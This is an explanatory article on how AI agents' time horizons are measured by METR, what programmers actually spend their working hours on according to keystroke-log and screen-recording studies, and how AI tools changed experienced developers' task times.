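# What fills the hours when skilled people complete software and research tasks

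## What does human completion time measure, and how does it differ from decision depth?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, read the output, edit files and try again over many steps. Since 2025, a common way to describe an agent's capability has been the length of the tasks it can finish, measured in human working time. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure. It finds out how long a skilled person takes to finish a task successfully (the task's human completion time), then estimates the human completion time at which an agent would succeed half the time, which is called the agent's time horizon.

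An eight-hour task doesn't necessarily require a plan that reaches eight hours ahead, though the word "horizon" in METR's "time horizon" may suggest that it does. People spend their working hours reading other people's code, typing, waiting for tests to finish, looking up forgotten commands, and deciding what to do. Only the deciding can require foresight, and many decisions need none. Researchers have timed these activities using keystroke logs, screen recordings and controlled experiments.

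### How METR rates a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, drawn mainly from three collections. One has 66 single-step questions that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from one minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, using only a set of examples to work out the rules. The third collection, RE-Bench, has seven machine-learning research tasks, each given a fixed rating of eight hours.

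METR estimates how long most of its tasks take by paying people to do them. These baseliners are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from highly ranked universities. On the longer tasks, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, METR records their screens and audio, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. They lack context, meaning prior knowledge of a particular codebase, its conventions and its history. METR designs its tasks to need little of it. Even so, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, since someone who already knows the project may be much faster.

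The rating is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the rating is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal (a few people take much longer than the rest) and because it predicted the agents' results better. One of the paper's main authors later estimated, in a note for METR, that using the ordinary average would lengthen the times by about 25%.

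### From ratings to a time horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the task's human completion time. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own *h* and *β*, fitted to bring the predicted successes as close as possible to the observed ones. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance is one half for any *β*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the predicted chance falls as tasks get longer.

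Suppose an agent has *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1. Its predicted chance of success on a two-hour task is 50%. For a 30-minute task, *t/h* is 0.25 and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. For an eight-hour task, *t/h* is 4 and the chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

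The formula uses only one property of a task, *t*, so it makes the same prediction for any two tasks that take people two hours, whether the time went into copying or into design. Agents don't perform equally well on tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks rated between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The rating doesn't explain why it always succeeded on some of these tasks and always failed on others.

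Human time can also grow without a task getting harder for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate human time to AI difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. Overhead may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of baseliners and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer.

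### How firm the ratings are

The original ratings draw on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of those hours come from 558 attempts at the longer tasks, an average of about four and a half hours per attempt. Only 286 of the 558 succeeded. METR had no usable timing for 21 tasks, so a researcher estimated their length.

Leaving out failed attempts makes the time ratings shorter. Say two people finish a task in three and five hours and two others give up after eight. The task is rated at just under four hours, even though half the people who tried it had good reason to think it would take longer. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks, where baseliners often succeed less than half the time. They still excluded the failures because many happened for reasons that do not apply to an AI: people lacked the right expertise, got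 bored, or were paid in a way that rewarded giving up early and moving on. When they computed a time horizon for the baseliners, as they would for an AI agent, they got about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying the baseliners for up to eight. They consider that figure artificially low.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the failed attempts back in, which raised agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Leaving out failed attempts therefore hardly affects estimates of how fast AI capabilities are growing, but it matters more for interpreting a particular eight-hour rating.

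Noise in the task-length ratings causes an error in the other direction. METR (2026), examining its own modelling choices, estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Most of the longest ratings are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading agents' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The two corrections are of similar size and opposite sign, but I would not assume they cancel.

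The longest ratings also rest on the fewest measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". An agent at that level passes most of the suite, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of tasks, mostly with estimated lengths.

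METR has since moved to longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks raise the limit on what the suite can measure, but estimated task lengths are less reliable than timed ones, according to METR's own figures.

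### Decision depth

Even exact ratings would not show how far ahead a person had to think. We use a separate quantity for that, provisionally called decision depth, which is the number of later steps a person must consider before they can tell which option is better.

One way to find a decision's depth is to compare the options while ignoring everything that comes afterwards, then compare them again with one later step in view, then two, and so on, assuming competent work throughout. The depth is the smallest number of later steps after which looking further no longer changes which option seems better. If the better option is clear without considering any later steps, the depth is zero. A step is something the worker could have done differently, such as an edit, a command or a new piece of code. Finer steps give bigger numbers, so depths are comparable only when the steps are about the same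 size.

Take a programmer who has to rename a function that appears in 40 files. Working by hand, and opening each file to make sure that the name there really refers to this function and not to another with the same name, the programmer might need three minutes a file, or two hours in all. There are at least 40 steps. At each one the choice is to change the name or leave it, and the file in front of the programmer settles the matter. Nothing about file 31 bears on what to do in file 6. The depth is zero nearly everywhere, and it would stay zero if there were 4,000 files. An editor with a rename command would cut the two hours to seconds without removing a single hard decision, because there were none to remove. (One could creep in: if strangers' programs also call the function, somebody has to decide whether to keep the old name working.)

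In a similar real case, an issue in METR's own code required adding simple comments to ten files. This took a maintainer about five minutes and an outside contractor 93.

A programmer starting a system that logs events must decide whether to save each event's time as local time or as universal time, which ignores time zones and daylight saving. Either takes a minute to type. The next four pieces of work are the code that saves the events, the code that loads them, a page listing them and a search by date, and all of them work equally well under both options. The fifth is a calculation of how much time passed between two events. On the autumn night when the clocks go back, 01:30 happens twice, and a file of local times does not show which 01:30 an entry belongs to. The calculation can be wrong by an hour, nobody can repair the old records from the file alone, and changing the format now means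 changing the four earlier pieces as well. The choice had a depth of five because the fifth piece of work was the first to show a difference between the options.

The table compares these two jobs with two others, using made-up but plausible times, to distinguish decision depth from the things it is easily confused with.

| Work | Human time | Steps | Options at each choice | Decision depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
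| Renaming a function in 40 files by hand | 2 hours | 40 or more | 2 | 0 |
| Choosing how to save the time of an event | 1 minute | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Picking the colour of a line in a chart | 1 minute | 1 | Hundreds | 0 |
| Working out one difficult formula, with the correct result at hand to check it | 1 hour | 1 | Very many | 0 |

The formula is the least clear case in the table. Finding it may well take some thinking ahead within that hour, and its decision depth might not be zero if each line of algebra counted as a step. But when the whole task counts as one step in a software project, the only difficulty is finding the formula, because once the result matches, no later work can show that another answer would have been better.

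Depth is a property of the choice, while lookahead (working out consequences in the mind before acting) is something a person does when making it. People can therefore use different amounts of lookahead on the same choice. An engineer who once spent a weekend fixing a daylight saving bug picks universal time over local time in a second, from memory, with no lookahead. Another person might think ahead for 20 minutes and reach the same answer. A third picks local time, runs into trouble and redoes the work, which takes perhaps a day. The choice has the same depth for all three, even though their completion times differ widely.

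METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. This excludes the clearest cases of tasks that are long but shallow. In METR's example, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. Renaming the function would not count as a two-hour task either, because 40 people could each take one file. The rule improves human completion time as a measure by tying it to work that has to happen in sequence.

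A task whose steps must be done in order doesn't necessarily have much decision depth. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The programmer has to remember earlier attempts but may not have to plan ahead. If every error message points clearly enough to the next fix, a programmer can spend a day on 30 successive fixes that couldn't be split among several people, without ever thinking about what happens two fixes later.

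Kwa and colleagues also write that very few tasks in their suite punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human timings more expensive to collect. They contrast this with chess, where one blunder can lose the game. When mistakes do little harm, a baseliner facing a deep choice can try an option and go back if it fails, instead of looking ahead. The detour adds to the successful time, and so to the rating. Exceptions include two tasks that ask for a hidden function and penalize every probe for information, so it helps to think about what a probe will leave open before using it.

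The difference between completion time and decision depth matters for the argument that training could produce AI systems that weigh future consequences internally even though nobody programmed them to. Some versions of the argument say that developers train and select agents for success on longer and longer tasks, that looking ahead helps on long tasks, and that the successful agents will therefore be ones that look ahead. Human completion times support the second step only to the extent that the hours involve lookahead. If most of the time in a task rated at eight hours goes to reading, recall, typing and waiting, an agent could pass by doing many shallow steps quickly and accurately, and its success would be little evidence of planning. If instead a few deep choices decide whether the task succeeds, the argument could hold even though those choices take only minutes. The argument therefore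 depends on both how much of the time goes to lookahead and how much the outcome depends on those choices, and completion time alone measures neither.

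## How much of the time goes to understanding code?

Two large studies of programmers at work put the share of time spent on program comprehension at 58% and 70%. Program comprehension means finding out what existing code does and why, by reading it, running it or consulting documents. Both studies used interaction logs, which are time-stamped records of keystrokes, mouse events and windows. These logs show when a programmer stopped typing but not why, so both research teams counted nearly every pause as comprehension. The figures therefore leave little room for planning, even though programmers may have been planning during some of those pauses.

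### The measurements

An older laboratory study used video instead of logs. In *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) gave ten students with strong Java skills 70 minutes to fix three faults in a small drawing program and add two features. The program had about 500 lines of code in nine files, with no comments or documentation. Every three minutes or so, an alert made the students stop and multiply two-digit numbers, to imitate colleagues asking for help. Two of the researchers then reviewed about 12 hours of screen video and noted when each action started and stopped.

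Excluding interruptions, the students spent about a fifth of their time reading code, a fifth editing it, a quarter searching for text and following connections between pieces of code, and a tenth testing the program. The researchers generally labeled time as "reading code" when they saw no other action, so that share probably includes some thinking with code on the screen. The paper also reports that 35% of the time went to the mechanics of navigation, such as scrolling, stepping through search results and finding a place again after leaving it. Both of the later log studies wrongly quote this figure as the share of time spent on understanding.

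Much of the code the students read was irrelevant. On average, a student spent about 25 minutes on such code, and 88% of a student's searches led to nothing the student used later in the task. Eight of the nine students who tried to fix a scrolling fault noticed that the program was painting only part of the canvas. They searched for a method with "paint" in its name and found one that had nothing to do with the fault. A guess like this can waste many minutes even though it is not a deep decision. The students lacked information about the code, and thinking several steps ahead probably would not have supplied it.

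*I Know What You Did Last Summer* (Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, 2015) logged 197 hours and about five million events from 18 programmers working on their own projects in Pharo, a programming environment for the Smalltalk language. Understanding took 69.9% of the time, rearranging windows 13.8%, activity outside Pharo 7.9%, editing 4.9% and navigation 3.6%. Seven of the 18 were professionals, but three PhD students supplied about 86% of the hours.

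In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues tracked the computer activity of 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two working weeks each. The participants worked on seven projects of between 0.3 and 11 million lines, and the software recorded their use of web browsers and document editors as well as programming tools. Comprehension took 57.6% of active time at the computer, navigation 24.0%, editing 5.0% and everything else 13.4%. Active time excludes meetings and lunch. It totaled 3,148 hours, with the median volunteer logging about 37 hours over the ten days.

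Only about 20 of the 57.6 percentage points came from the programming environment, where people mostly read code. Browsers accounted for 27 and document editors for 10. Searching the web for how a library works reasonably counts as program comprehension, but the browser time also includes email. In a random sample of 3,000 of the web pages, about a fifth were for communication or for project and company administration, such as filing monthly reports.

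### From keystrokes to percentages

Xia and colleagues took their method, with small changes, from Minelli and colleagues. It has four steps.

1. The software records each keystroke, mouse movement, scroll and click, with the time in milliseconds and the window where it happened.
2. It cuts this stream wherever the programmer switches windows or lets more than one second pass without an event. The events between two cuts form a burst (the papers call it a "spree").
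3. Each burst gets one label. Sometimes the window settles it: a burst in the list of project files is navigation, and one in the panel that shows a program's output is comprehension. Elsewhere, a burst with only mouse movement or scrolling is comprehension, and one that is more than half typing is editing. Any other burst is navigation if it has more navigation events than comprehension events, and otherwise comprehension.
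4. The software adds up the lengths of the bursts under each label. It then adds every pause between one second and five minutes to comprehension, whatever came before or after it.

The time counted as editing and navigation excludes pauses, so the 5% for editing covers only bursts of typing. Minelli and colleagues discard pauses longer than five minutes. Xia and colleagues count pauses of between five minutes and an hour as working time, but not as comprehension.

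This invented log covers ten minutes of a programmer fixing a bug in how a program exports dates. The software has access only to the second column.

| Seconds | Events in the log | What the programmer is doing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Clicks in the file list | Finding the right file | Navigation |
| 105 | None | Reading the export function | Comprehension |
| 10 | Scrolling | Reading the rest of it | Comprehension |
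| 150 | None | Deciding between two possible fixes | Comprehension |
| 30 | Typing | Writing the fix and saving it, which starts the tests | Editing |
| 60 | None | Waiting for the tests | Comprehension |
| 10 | Mouse movement over the test output | Reading the error message | Comprehension |
| 120 | None | Answering a message on a phone | Comprehension |
| 25 | Typing | Correcting the fix | Editing |
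| 75 | None, until the next keystroke | Working out what the next feature will need | Comprehension |

Under the rule, 530 of the 600 seconds (88%) count as comprehension, 9% as editing and 2.5% as navigation. The programmer actually spent 125 seconds reading, or 21% of the time. Deciding and planning took 225 seconds, the phone 120 and the tests 60. The log would have been the same if the programmer had spent every pause reading code, or had known the code by heart and spent every pause planning.

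Because of the five-minute limit, a phone interruption of 299 seconds would have counted entirely as comprehension, while none of a 301-second interruption would have. Real typing also has more pauses than the table shows, and when a programmer stops for a second and a half to find a bracket, that time counts as comprehension.

### How much rests on the pauses

Minelli and colleagues attribute 69.9% of the time in the Pharo data to understanding code, and pauses make up 65.5 percentage points of that. Inspecting the state of a running program adds 0.9 points, and moving the mouse without clicking adds 3.5. Screen recordings of some sessions showed that people often move the mouse along the lines as they read. The log therefore has signs of reading or inspection for about 4% of the time, and no recorded activity for about 66%.

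The authors' 70% for understanding includes planning by definition. They describe a pause as the moment when a programmer reflects on the code just written and plans the next steps, and they count both as understanding. The log doesn't show what programmers were thinking about during pauses, so deciding what to do could have taken anywhere from none of the time to almost two thirds of it. Finding that out takes another method, such as asking people to think aloud.

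Xia and colleagues don't report pauses separately, so we can't do the same subtraction for their 57.6%. But they use the same rule, so their figure has the same ambiguity.

### The case for the rule

The one-second cutoff comes from psychology. People respond more slowly to a second signal while they are still processing a first, a delay called the psychological refractory period. Both teams take a gap longer than this delay as a sign that mental work has begun. The cutoff is a reasonable way to exclude the time it takes to move from one key to the next. But a longer gap doesn't show that a person is trying to understand code, or doing any mental work, since someone waiting for a test to finish also stops typing for more than a second.

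Both teams also tried other cutoffs. Minelli and colleagues report that values from 0.15 to 1.5 seconds did not affect their findings. In Xia and colleagues' study, comprehension falls from 61.1% of the time with a cutoff of 0.5 seconds to 53.0% with a cutoff of 1.5 seconds. It stays above half throughout, so the choice of one second doesn't explain the result. But these tests only change how many very short gaps count as pauses, and a two-minute gap counts as comprehension at every setting. Neither paper reports testing the five-minute limit, which Xia and colleagues base on observation and interviews showing that longer gaps usually meant a break or a chat with colleagues.

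Minelli and colleagues concede that programmers may have spent some pauses checking their phones. But their figure also leaves out some time spent understanding code, such as reading documentation outside Pharo, and they believe the two errors cancel out. Time outside Pharo was only 7.9% of the total, so even if programmers had spent all of it on documentation, the errors could cancel out only if no more than about an eighth of the pause time went to something other than understanding. The researchers also say that their interpretation of the pauses still needs to be checked against direct observation.

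Xia and colleagues ran the only such check in either paper, and it was small. They recorded the screens of two developers for four hours each while the logging software ran. The software found 2,840 bursts for one developer and 1,643 for the other. The developers then watched the videos and said what they had been doing in the bursts labelled as comprehension. Comprehension took 58.26% and 62.38% of their time according to the software, and 58.31% and 62.30% according to the developers' answers.

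That is extremely close agreement, but it concerns the bursts. The paper describes no step in which the developers said what they were doing during the pauses. Their labels may have covered some pauses, since they marked where one activity changed to another rather than judging each burst separately. But they had only four labels (comprehension, navigation, editing and other), and none was for planning or waiting. If both totals included the pauses without anyone checking what happened in them, the totals would agree closely whatever people had been doing.

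A later experiment, reported in *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension* (Bouraffa, Fuhrmann and Maalej, 2023), gives another reason for caution. It adapted the rule, with a ten-minute limit, for 20 people answering questions about the code of a scrapbook app. Half of them used ordinary tabs and half could spread files out on a canvas. Nobody could edit anything, so the whole session was an exercise in comprehension. Yet the rule counted about 54% of the logged time as understanding in both groups. The rest went to opening files, highlighting lines and arranging the screen. That 54% is slightly less than the rule gave for professionals doing all kinds of development work, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because the software in this experiment logged fewer kinds of event. Even so, such a figure depends a good deal on how the software divides up the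 time, as well as on how much understanding the work requires.

### Who spends more, and on what

Comparisons within one study are safer because the study treats everyone's pauses the same way. Xia and colleagues found that comprehension took 66.4% of the time for developers with less than three years of professional work, 56.0% for those with three to five years, and 44.4% for those with more than five.

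Experienced people may well read code faster, but experience with similar projects also shortens design decisions, and both savings appear in a log as fewer pauses. One of the senior developers, who had worked on more than 20 projects, told the researchers that he could look at a requirements document and know how the code would be written, because most of the projects were alike. He added that he would still need a lot of time to understand an unfamiliar kind of project. When the researchers later showed him the results, he was surprised, because senior people also review others' code and design whole systems, which in his experience takes more understanding.

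The stage of the project made a smaller difference. Comprehension took an average of 63.2% of the time on released products in maintenance and 53.5% on products still in development. The paper gives the same two averages for Java and C# projects, although those groups contain different projects, so one of the pairs is probably a copying error. Weighting the paper's figures for individual projects by the number of participants gives about 63% for maintenance and 54% for development, so the gap looks real. The interviewees attributed it to staff turnover and to older products having more code.

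The best evidence that the long silences contain a lot of real comprehension comes from 200 sessions, chosen at random from those with more than 20 minutes of comprehension. Two of the researchers replayed each session from screenshots and events and recorded what seemed to be slowing the developer down. They could record several causes for one session.

| Cause | Sessions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate comments in the code | 92 |
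| Rewording web searches and going through the results | 83 |
| Missing, ambiguous or incomplete documents | 79 |
| Meaningless names for parts of the code | 75 |
| Very long classes or methods | 63 |
| Inconsistent coding styles | 42 |
| Tracing behaviour through layers of related classes | 38 |
| Searching for the right document | 12 |

One method opened five files through objects named "br1" to "br5", and developers reading it kept going back to the top to see which was which. One developer spent half an hour on a class of more than 2,000 lines while looking for a fault. Another, puzzled by a database error, had to reword a web search twice before finding a relevant answer. Better names, comments or search results would have saved much of the time in cases like these, and none of these cases obviously required planning far ahead.

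However, we can't tell from the exercise how much time developers spent making decisions. The researchers started from a list of causes that ten interviewees had given for slow comprehension, and "choosing between designs" was not on it. Their category for sessions that fitted no cause stayed empty, but a session could easily contain both bad comments and a hard choice, and the researchers would have recorded only the comments. In one session, a developer spent more than two hours on a requirements document whose rules for transferring money between funds were too short and unclear. The developer may have spent some of that time working out what the author meant and some deciding what the software should do.

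### Other ways to count a silence

More careful labelling would not fully settle how much time goes to understanding code, because researchers don't agree on what comprehension is. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, points out that most studies never define it and in effect treat it as whatever their tasks measure. The few studies that compare common measures of comprehension mostly find that the measures don't correlate.

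*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 70% figure as the share of time that developers spend on activities such as reading, navigating and reviewing code. But Minelli and colleagues counted navigation separately, and almost all of their 70% was pauses. Sergeyuk and colleagues use their own, far larger log of about 152 million events from 800 developers over two years to compare how developers with and without AI assistants write, delete and reuse code.

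Other recent work treats pauses differently. *IRIS* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing how a piece of prose was written, classes a long pause before a burst of text as planning. In the invented log above, that convention would correctly label the 150 seconds spent choosing a fix, but it would also count the two minutes on the phone as planning. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) uses breaks in typing to measure how engaged students are, so a long pause suggests that attention has lapsed. The same gap in a log can therefore count as understanding, planning or distraction, depending on the researcher's convention.

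Some studies record pauses without interpreting them. *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (2026) presents a viewer that lets teachers replay a student's programming session and lists pauses separately from active time. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sorts recordings of developers working with an AI coding agent into 14 activities, including being idle. It reports how long people had code in view but does not treat that as time spent understanding, "because the recording alone cannot show its purpose".

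Eye tracking can help narrow down what someone is doing during a pause in typing. *Combining heavy-tailed keystroke dynamics with eye tracking reveals temporal flexibility* (2026) pairs typing pauses with a record of where people looked as they solved physics problems on a screen. The same equipment could identify the minutes programmers spend looking at a phone. It would be less able to show whether a programmer who stares at a line of code for two minutes is working out what the line does or deciding whether to replace it.

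## What do recordings of experts in their own projects show, with and without AI?

Screen recordings show the difference between pauses that look identical in a keystroke log, such as waiting for a test to run and reading documentation. METR collected such recordings in 2025 to find out whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools made them slower. METR also labelled what the programmers were doing in many of the recordings, so the experiment also shows how experts spend their time on code they already know.

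### The trial

Sixteen developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours each on average. An issue is a recorded task on a project, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. The developer completes it by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to the code that another developer usually reviews. All the issues were real work the developers wanted done on large open-source projects, such as the Haskell compiler and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. On average, the developers had worked on theirs for five years.

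Each developer listed issues in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each issue. If it was, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If it wasn't, they could use search engines but not generative AI. METR paid developers $150 an hour. The time counted for each issue included making any changes the reviewer asked for.

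These developers worked in code they knew well, whereas METR's baseliners are paid to attempt tasks in code they have never seen. For about half of the issues they rated for familiarity, the developers said they had done that type of task several times before or were expert at it. Little of their time should have gone to learning how the project works, so the issues done without AI are a good place to look for deliberate planning.

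### What the labellers recorded

METR had people label 128 recordings totalling 143 hours, or 29% of all the time the developers spent. The labellers worked at a resolution of about ten seconds and used 27 categories, which the researchers combined into eight groups. The researchers then dropped recordings that showed cheating, were broken for more than a tenth of their length, or differed in length by more than a fifth from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours. AI was allowed in 44 of them, so the evidence on work without AI comes from 30 issues.

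The instructions to labellers defined the activities that matter most here as follows.

| Label | What the labeller had to judge |
|---|---|
| Reading code | The developer is mainly reading existing code, or moving around the project to find it |
| Reading documentation | The developer is reading text other than code, about this project or another tool |
| Writing code | The developer is mostly editing, perhaps with some reading and navigation mixed in |
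| Running tests | The developer is running tests and looking at the results |
| Compiling | The developer is waiting for code to compile |
| Thinking | The developer is at the computer and seems to be working out what to do next |
| Paused | The developer seems to have left the computer |

Reading and writing often alternate, so METR's labelling instructions included a rule of thumb. A stretch counts as writing if the developer is writing for more than half of it, and reading gets its own label only when it lasts longer than about 30 seconds. If a programmer types for 20 seconds, looks at the code for 15, and repeats this for several minutes, METR's labellers would call the whole period writing. In the log studies, pauses of more than a second count as comprehension, so 43% of the same period would be comprehension. Shares of "reading" from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable,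 and METR's will tend to be lower for the same behaviour.

"Thinking" is the closest label to deliberate planning, and the log studies had nothing like it. But labellers could apply it only when someone appeared to be thinking and wasn't visibly doing anything else. A developer choosing between two designs while scrolling through a file would appear to be reading code, and one sitting still could be planning or looking at a phone. None of the eight groups is for thinking. Some of it probably ended up in the group for idle and miscellaneous time, which the paper describes as time when the recording shows no activity.

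Without AI, the time falls into five groups: writing code, testing and debugging, reading or searching for information, managing the environment and versions of the code, and idle or miscellaneous time. Becker and colleagues chart the share and average minutes for each group, but in the text they describe only how the two conditions differ and give no figures for work without AI. The trial is therefore more useful for showing how the mix of activities changes with AI than for estimating how much time planning takes.

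### Which work the recordings leave out

The 74 recordings average 68 minutes, while issues in the whole trial took about two hours. The labellers started with the shortest recordings to finish more of them, and Becker and colleagues warn that this may bias the time shares. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) reports, based on correspondence with the researchers, that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns were never labelled. Developers also often didn't record small changes made after a review.

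Other selection happened before recording started. METR asked developers to split large issues into pieces of two hours or less, and one participant described the resulting tasks as the usual kind of work "but sampled from the small end". The trial did not include design discussions. Developers deliberately dropped 24 issues, 11 of them because they turned out too hard. Another participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended work that was hard to describe as an issue.

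I expect planning to take the most time in long, open-ended and unexpectedly hard tasks, and nearly all of these selections removed such tasks. If the charts show little thinking, that is decent evidence about well-defined issues that take an hour or so in familiar code, but much weaker evidence about an eight-hour task.

### How the mix changed with AI

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the AI (about 4% of the time) and reviewed and cleaned up its output (about 9%). They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. Overall, the issues took 19% longer, and METR later gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

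These shares are easy to misread because the tasks took longer with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* says that developers spent less time on testing when they used AI. Newman, after adjusting for the longer tasks, concludes that testing, debugging and managing the environment took about the same time in both conditions, and that idle time was considerably higher with AI. The two accounts may disagree because the first compares shares of the total and the second compares minutes. If testing takes 20 minutes in both conditions and the whole task grows from 100 minutes to 119 with AI, testing's share falls from 20% to 17%.

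For every 100 minutes an issue would have taken without AI, it took 119 with AI. Reviewing took 9% of that time, or about 11 minutes, and waiting took 4%, or about five, so together they account for most of the extra 19. If testing and environment time stayed the same, prompting and extra idleness took slightly more time than developers saved on coding and searching. These minutes are approximate because the percentages come from 44 labelled issues, while the slowdown was measured across all 246 and was probably smaller for the labelled ones.

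A coin flip assigned each issue to a condition, so the issues in the two conditions should have required about the same decisions on average. Yet they took different amounts of time, and developers spent that time differently. At least some of the time a person takes to complete a task therefore depends on how they do the work, not on the decisions it requires. But AI may also have changed the scope of the work. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, although this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). One developer said that without AI he would have put less effort into improving his project's tools.

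The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. People who misjudge whether they worked faster or slower are unlikely to remember accurately how many minutes they spent planning, so surveys that ask programmers to estimate how they divide their day deserve some suspicion.

### What the experts already knew

In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk on the trial, Becker (2025) suggested that an expert may already know the solution when starting an issue, so most of the remaining work is typing. Explaining the task to an AI would then add work. The recordings cannot confirm this, because they don't show when a developer settled on a solution. But two other findings fit it. The slowdown was larger on issues where developers reported more experience with that type of task, though Becker and colleagues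 call this only moderate evidence. And one developer said the scope of his work didn't vary, because he knew from experience how to make the changes.

Another participant complained that AI models lacked the context to tell that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. Deleting a line like that can look harmless for a long time, until someone runs an old program that depends on it. In the terms used earlier, the choice has considerable decision depth. But the maintainer makes it with no lookahead, by remembering why the line is there, so a recording would show at most a second or two of reading.

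Developers could therefore record little time thinking even on issues that contained many deep choices. They may have worked out the consequences years earlier, or learned them when something broke. An agent new to the project would have to find that information in the code, work out the consequences itself, or get them wrong.

AI may also have taken over some of the thinking. One developer said that with AI he "didn't really think about some of the problems", and another said the work felt like less effort. A third noticed no difference in effort or approach. These accounts are mixed and the trial had no reliable measure of thinking, so it cannot show whether planning time rose or fell.

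Becker also describes how handing over part of a task can slow a developer down. Suppose a developer can do tasks A and B, while an AI does A faster but cannot do B. If B requires knowing how A was done, the developer has to study the AI's version of A before starting B, and may finish sooner by doing both tasks alone. As in METR's debugging example, the later step requires knowledge of earlier work, but not necessarily planning.

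### Why time per task became hard to measure

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as current. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had come into wide use. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

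METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. One participant reported avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

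Suppose a developer has one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it, and another that takes two hours either way. If the developer submits only the second task to the experiment, the results will show no benefit from AI, although AI would have cut the total for both tasks from 22 hours to four. METR thinks developers were probably getting a larger speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence for how much larger.

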